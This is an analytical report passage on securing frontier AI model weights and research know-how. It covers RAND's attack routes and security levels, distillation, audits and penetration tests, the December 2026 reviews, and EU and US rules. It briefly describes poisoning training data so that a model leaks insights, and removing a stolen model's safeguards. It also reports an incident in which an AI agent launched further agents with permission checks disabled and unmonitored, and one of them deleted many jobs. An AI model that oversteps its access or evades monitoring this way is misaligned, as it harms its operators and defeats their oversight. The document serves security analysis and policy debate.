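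RAND identifies 44 attack routes, in the same nine groups it used for weights. Six are new: former employees, coaxing information out of staff, surveillance from outside, surveillance from inside, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, and poisoning training data so that a model leaks the insights. Experts rated several routes, including exposed credentials and former employees, as feasible even for amateurs. Only one of the 20 participants was an expert in AI research, so the ratings are better evidence of how ideas leak than of how much strict secrecy would hinder researchers.

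A page explaining attention, the core mechanism of modern language models, might fit in 3 kilobytes, about 700 million times smaller than our 2-terabyte model, and people don't need a computer to pass it on. Workshop participants told RAND that such an idea could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A developer can keep weights on a few servers and log every read, but engineers have to know an idea to use it, and they still know it after they leave. Outsiders can also infer some ideas from the product. Once the first models that reasoned before answering came out, every competitor could see that the approach worked.

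RAND's main defence is compartmentalization, which means dividing know-how so that few people or machines hold all of it. Its five insight security levels (ISLs) match the five classes of attacker from its earlier study, and their measures add to those for protecting weights.

| Level | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|
| ISL1 | Intrusion detection, monitoring software on key devices |
| ISL2 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it, exit procedures |
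| ISL3 | Formal compartments, monitoring of staff behaviour, no personal devices for research |
| ISL4 | Encryption between compartments, strict travel rules, planted false information to trace leaks |
| ISL5 | Nobody works in two top compartments, no remote work, living quarters on site |

If 200 researchers work in ten equal compartments, a spy in one compartment learns roughly a tenth of the recipe. But progress often comes from combining ideas from different areas, and RAND acknowledges that the ISL5 rule would be particularly hard on researchers. Despite this separation, a coding assistant that can read the whole codebase may reveal one team's methods to another, and ISL4 allows only assistants that run locally.

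### Is it pointless to guard the weights?

Even if a rival can buy a model's answers and hire its engineers, there is still a reason to spend billions on a building that protects the weights. Someone who steals the weights gets the whole model at once, including abilities that a distiller would not have thought to ask about, and can remove its safeguards. A distiller gets only part of the model's ability, months later, after paying for the answers and the training. Someone who steals an idea still needs chips, data and skilled staff to turn it into a model.

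Stealing the weights also makes other ways of copying the model easier. The thief can distill the model on their own machines, where they can see its full reasoning and every token's probability without risking a ban. RAND notes that weights can reveal some of the methods used to produce them. A developer that stopped guarding its weights because its model can be distilled anyway would therefore make distillation easier.

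The case for protecting weights is strongest for models the developer has decided not to release. Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public can't use. Filters offer some protection for models on sale. Z.ai gave up trying to distill cyber skills from Claude Fable because Fable's safeguards, which a stolen copy would not have had, spoiled the results. It then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another company's model, whose safeguards it considered weaker.

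The objection is more convincing for a model that is widely available and will soon be out of date. If rivals can distill most of its ability within six months, stronger weight security protects only a six-month lead and whatever ability they can't distill. A developer should then compare the cost of SL5 with the value of that advantage, not with the full cost of training.

A company needs to decide separately how well to protect its know-how. RAND suggests that a company could reasonably protect its weights at security level 4 and its know-how at level 2 if it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights. That looks less sensible if the company's newest methods would let a well-equipped rival train an equally good model.

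## What developers do and how outsiders can check

People outside a company cannot easily tell how well it guards its weights, partly because a full description of the defences would help an attacker. Outsiders need assurance, which means evidence that security controls exist and work.

Suppose a developer limits egress to 20 gigabytes a day. Its announcement of the limit is a promise. An auditor can compare the settings of the device that enforces the limit with a standard and sign a certificate, which covers only the systems the auditor examined, at the time of the visit. In a penetration test, hired attackers try to get data out past the limit. Good assurance would combine all of these with the device's records for the past year, the alarm raised during the test, and the staff's response to it.

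A penetration test is most informative when the attackers get in. In September 2026, researchers from a small Indian firm called Hacktron broke into OpenAI using Anthropic's Claude, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). They did so as part of a bug-hunting programme (Rao, 2026, *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*). A successful break-in proves that there was a hole, but a failed attempt proves much less. Suppose a real attacker would succeed 1% of the time. The chance that a series of independent tests would all fail anyway is:

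100 tests: 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

300 tests: 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

Testers would have to fail about 300 times in a row before even a 1% success rate looked unlikely, and they would have to be as good as the attackers. No company can hire a thousand people for several years to imitate a top-priority state operation.

Controls can also fail without anyone noticing. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report, describes a case from outside weight security. For 11 months, the filters meant to block dangerous biology requests were off for contractors who rate the models' answers, across about 133 million exchanges, without the company realizing it. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the log of what they would have caught. Anthropic's later review found no evidence of concerning misuse.

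### The December 2026 reviews

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, a level that isn't meant to stop state attackers. The ratings come from two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

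Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. The objection is reasonable, because much of SL3 concerns things outsiders cannot see, such as how many accounts can read the weights and whether the second person really checks a request. Reviewers without access could have rated the company too low or too high.

But Anthropic concedes in its August report, as ai.rud.is explains, that its ASL-3 protections still don't cover sophisticated insiders or states with new chains of zero-days. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer can stop such attackers yet. RAND's SL3 covers insiders, so Anthropic isn't claiming to meet all of SL3 if it excludes sophisticated ones. "At or just below" therefore looks about right for Anthropic, even without the leaked reviews.

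The excluded group could also include many ordinary engineers, because Anthropic's policy has defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has persistent access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process the weights.

The August report lists ten controls, including egress limits, two-party approval for access to weights, hardware security keys and hourly re-authentication for powerful cloud accounts. Anthropic redacted caveats to six of them and didn't identify which six, so readers can't tell whether, for example, the egress limit has an important exception. Hiding the caveats from attackers makes sense, but somebody independent then has to read the full version.

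Anthropic expects weight security to get harder because it is adding computing sites whose security varies and because attackers' abilities are growing faster than defences. The company also points out that its efforts against distillation make stealing the weights more attractive to rivals that can't buy the model's answers.

### Which attackers the promises leave out

Developers describe their security commitments so differently that it is difficult to rank them.

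| Developer and framework | What it commits to | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2026 report | Protection from criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies | Sophisticated insiders, states with new zero-days |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | SL2 to SL4, depending on what the model can do | Adoption may depend on what other developers do |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A list of controls for models with "High" capability | No standard yet for "Critical" models |
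| xAI, August 2025 | Protection from a motivated non-state attacker | States |

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is the easiest to compare with RAND's scale because it uses the same levels. It recommends SL2 for a model that could help people build weapons of mass destruction and SL4 for one that could fully automate AI research. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists types of control without naming the attackers they should stop, so an outsider can check whether a control exists but not whether it is strong enough. For "Critical" models, the April 2025 version required OpenAI to halt development until it had defined suitable controls.

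Anthropic has narrowed its own security commitments while recommending stricter ones for the whole industry. It added the exclusion of sophisticated insiders in May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4. Version 3 of its scaling policy, from February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should have to do. According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the industry list includes SL4 and protection against insiders, including the chief executive. That standard is much higher than ASL-3, and Anthropic does not promise to meet it alone.

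Anthropic publishes dated security goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap and records every change to them. In May 2026, it postponed a project on extreme security measures from May to September and wrote that it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototype isolated environments to measure how much they slow people down, but these lacked matching physical security. It planned to run some models in isolation soon. It had also begun signing all its internal token traffic to check the traffic's integrity, which has so far caught one harmless glitch.

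The largest security goal in Anthropic's roadmap is to complete a "strong majority" of a list of improvements by 1 July 2027. In the same roadmap, Anthropic considers it plausible that AI could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. The company expects to have met most of its goals by then, but given these dates, the main security work could finish several months after the models that most need it arrive. Anthropic also warns that it can't assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers, so the roadmap commits it to doing the work but not to achieving a particular result.

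### What the law requires

| Rule | What developers must do | What they must disclose | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Name the attackers they defend against and protect the model accordingly | Framework and model reports to the EU's AI Office; a serious breach, such as weight theft, within 5 days | The AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework that covers the security of unreleased weights | The framework, with redactions; critical incidents within 15 days | The state attorney general, with no compulsory outside audit |
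| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | Incidents within 72 hours | A new office in the state's financial regulator, and the attorney general |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Nothing, because participation is voluntary | Access to advanced models for up to 30 days before release | Federal agencies |

The EU rules go furthest on security. The AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the buildings that house them. The code of practice is voluntary, but signing it is the simplest way for a company to show that it complies with the Act. Under the code's safety and security chapter, a developer sets a security goal that covers outside attackers, insiders and any other attackers it expects. An appendix lists measures for meeting the goal and ways to check them, including outside reviews and mock attacks. A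 developer may substitute other measures that work as well. A model is exempt if a more capable one is free to download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the developer chooses which attackers to expect, and the code doesn't set a minimum level such as SL3.

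California leaves even more to the developer. SB 53 applies in full to companies with over $500 million in revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must describe how they secure unreleased weights, but the law doesn't specify how secure the weights must be. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so a spy agency could steal a model and use it quietly for years without the developer having to report the theft. New York's amended law closely follows California's but adds a new office and raises the maximum fine to $3 million for repeat violations.

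No federal statute yet requires frontier developers in general to protect their weights. The June 2026 order set up voluntary government vetting of advanced models before release, although officials had not fully developed the process by the end of that month, as O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. The vetting concerns national security risks from the models themselves, not how well a company guards them. The 2026 defence authorization act requires the Pentagon to write security requirements for the AI it buys, but these would bind only its suppliers.

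Companies have made proposals of their own. Anthropic (2026) published a framework for legislation in June that would apply to large developers whose models took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, a tenth of California's threshold. They would have to:

- maintain a security programme covering weights, training systems and insiders, in proportion to the harm a breach could do
- describe it publicly in general terms and give a government agency the details on request
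- run regular penetration tests and tell the agency what kinds of problem they found and whether they had fixed them
- report any theft of weights within 15 days, whether or not anyone is hurt

The reporting duty would close the gap in California's law. The weak point is that the developer would mostly test its own security, although independent evaluators would review its assessment of its models' dangers. Anthropic suggests trying tests run by or with government agencies, but only "as the field matures".

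### Standards for data centres

A law that requires "adequate" security needs a standard that defines "adequate". The AI Action Plan of July 2025 led to NIST's SP 800-239. In a passage about military and intelligence use, the plan assigned data-centre standards to NIST and to defence and intelligence agencies.

RAND is working on a lower security level than the one the SL5 standard covers. The programme for a workshop that NIST (2026) held in July included a RAND talk on an "SL3 Standard" and a government official's talk on a framework for data-centre security standards. Without an SL3 standard, two assessors could disagree about whether a company had reached SL3. A requirement to "make copying difficult" is open to argument, but an assessor can test whether "no account can read more than 1 gigabyte of weights a day without a second approval" (an invented example).

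SL3 is a sensible level to standardise first because the leading companies seem to be close to it and don't need new chips or buildings to reach it. An SL3 standard would also have settled some of the argument about the December reviews. However, customers and legislators may take an SL3 certificate to mean that a model is safe from China.

### Letting someone else look

Developers can have their defences checked without publishing them, by showing the details to a reviewer who publishes only a judgement. For example, Anthropic gave non-public material to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, for a review of the part of its February risk report on automated research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. A METR employee also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for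 monitoring its own models and found several new weaknesses, only some of which the company has fixed.

Both exercises show that an outsider with access can reach an unwelcome conclusion and publish it, although neither was a review of weight security. But the arrangement depends on the developer's goodwill. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, had the authority to request an outside review of the August report but had not done so.

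Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have access similar to an employee's, as its chief executive explains (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). They could watch a control operate for months, which an auditor on a short visit can't do. But they also add to the number of insiders, and attackers have a reason to bribe anyone who can see how the weights are stored. Anthropic's June proposal would therefore require evaluators with privileged access to have strong security themselves.

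### Why voluntary effort may fall short

The usual case for compulsory security is an argument about incentives:

1. Developers pay for security, both in money and in slower research.
2. Much of the harm from a theft falls on other people.
3. Rivals who spend less on security move faster.
4. Customers, insurers and courts don't make developers pay for the harm to others.
5. Developers left to themselves will therefore spend too little.

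Suppose a theft would cost the developer $2 billion and everyone else $20 billion, and a new measure would cut the chance of theft by 5 percentage points. The measure is worth $100 million to the developer and $1.1 billion to society as a whole. If it costs $300 million, the developer won't buy it, even though buying it would leave society $800 million better off.

The least controversial premise is that better security burdens developers. In *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, Mehta (2026) reports Rosen as saying that it would mean isolating systems, controlling suppliers more strictly and restricting employees' access, all of which could slow development. The harm to others is harder to measure, because nobody has yet traced a disaster to a stolen frontier model. But the argument fails only if that harm is small. If others would lose only $3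 billion in the example, the measure would be worth $250 million in total and the developer would be right to refuse it.

The argument depends on a premise about customers and courts that people often leave out. If courts made developers pay for all the harm a thief did with a stolen model, developers would have good reason to prevent theft. In practice, a victim would have to trace an attack to a particular stolen model and then show that its developer had been careless. In a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei wants to keep existing liability and argues that obeying AI laws shouldn't protect a company from it. Mowshowitz agrees but doubts that liability can be enough on its own.

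In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes "intense competitive pressure" on each company not to slow down alone. The signatories wanted government help with slowing AI development, so they had a reason to stress the pressure, but they also experience it firsthand.

#### Anthropic's delay

In November 2026, Anthropic then slowed down alone, delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, mainly to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended) and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. He also noted that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would equal half of a three-month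 gap.

This is evidence against the strongest form of the argument, in which no company can slow down without falling behind. Amodei thinks competition can also push companies toward responsible practices, an effect he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in the practice.

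That mechanism should work better for things that recruits can see. A six-week delay makes the news, but recruits can't tell whether a company limits egress to 20 gigabytes a day or 20 terabytes. Competition for reputation may therefore produce visible gestures more readily than effective security. Anthropic has not shown outsiders what the higher standard is or whether it will have met it by January, so for now the delay is costly evidence of intent but not assurance that the standard will be met. Anthropic also narrowed its security standard shortly before a launch in 2025, as the incentive argument would lead us to expect.

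Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had made a similar complaint about earlier slowdowns. He told Fortune (2026) in September that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions, and that companies still seemed to lack serious preventative controls. One delay by one company doesn't resolve those concerns. The incentive argument still holds as a claim about what companies will usually do, and that is enough to justify some regulation.

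#### Would a law only produce paperwork?

A law might not help even if voluntary effort falls short, because a company can satisfy a checklist without being secure. In an incident from Anthropic's August report, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources, and the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off. Anthropic wasn't monitoring any of them, and found out because one deleted a large number of jobs. "Centralized monitoring" is one of the ten controls on the company's list, and an auditor using a checklist would probably have marked it as in place.

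If California's law punishes a company for breaking its own framework, a vague framework is the safest for the company. A developer that promises SL4 and reaches SL3 could be in more legal trouble than a rival that has worse security but promised only "appropriate measures".

Both problems are reasons to regulate results more than documents. A regulator could have each developer store a decoy file as large as its best model and under the same protection, then choose testers to try to steal it. The testers could start from outside the network, from an ordinary engineer's account and from an AI agent's credentials. The developer would have to report how far they got and how long staff took to notice. A company couldn't pass this test by writing a better policy. But passing would be weak evidence that it could stop a state that can spend years on an attack and use spies. For those attackers,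 regulators would have to judge the design itself, with help from intelligence agencies that know how such operations work.
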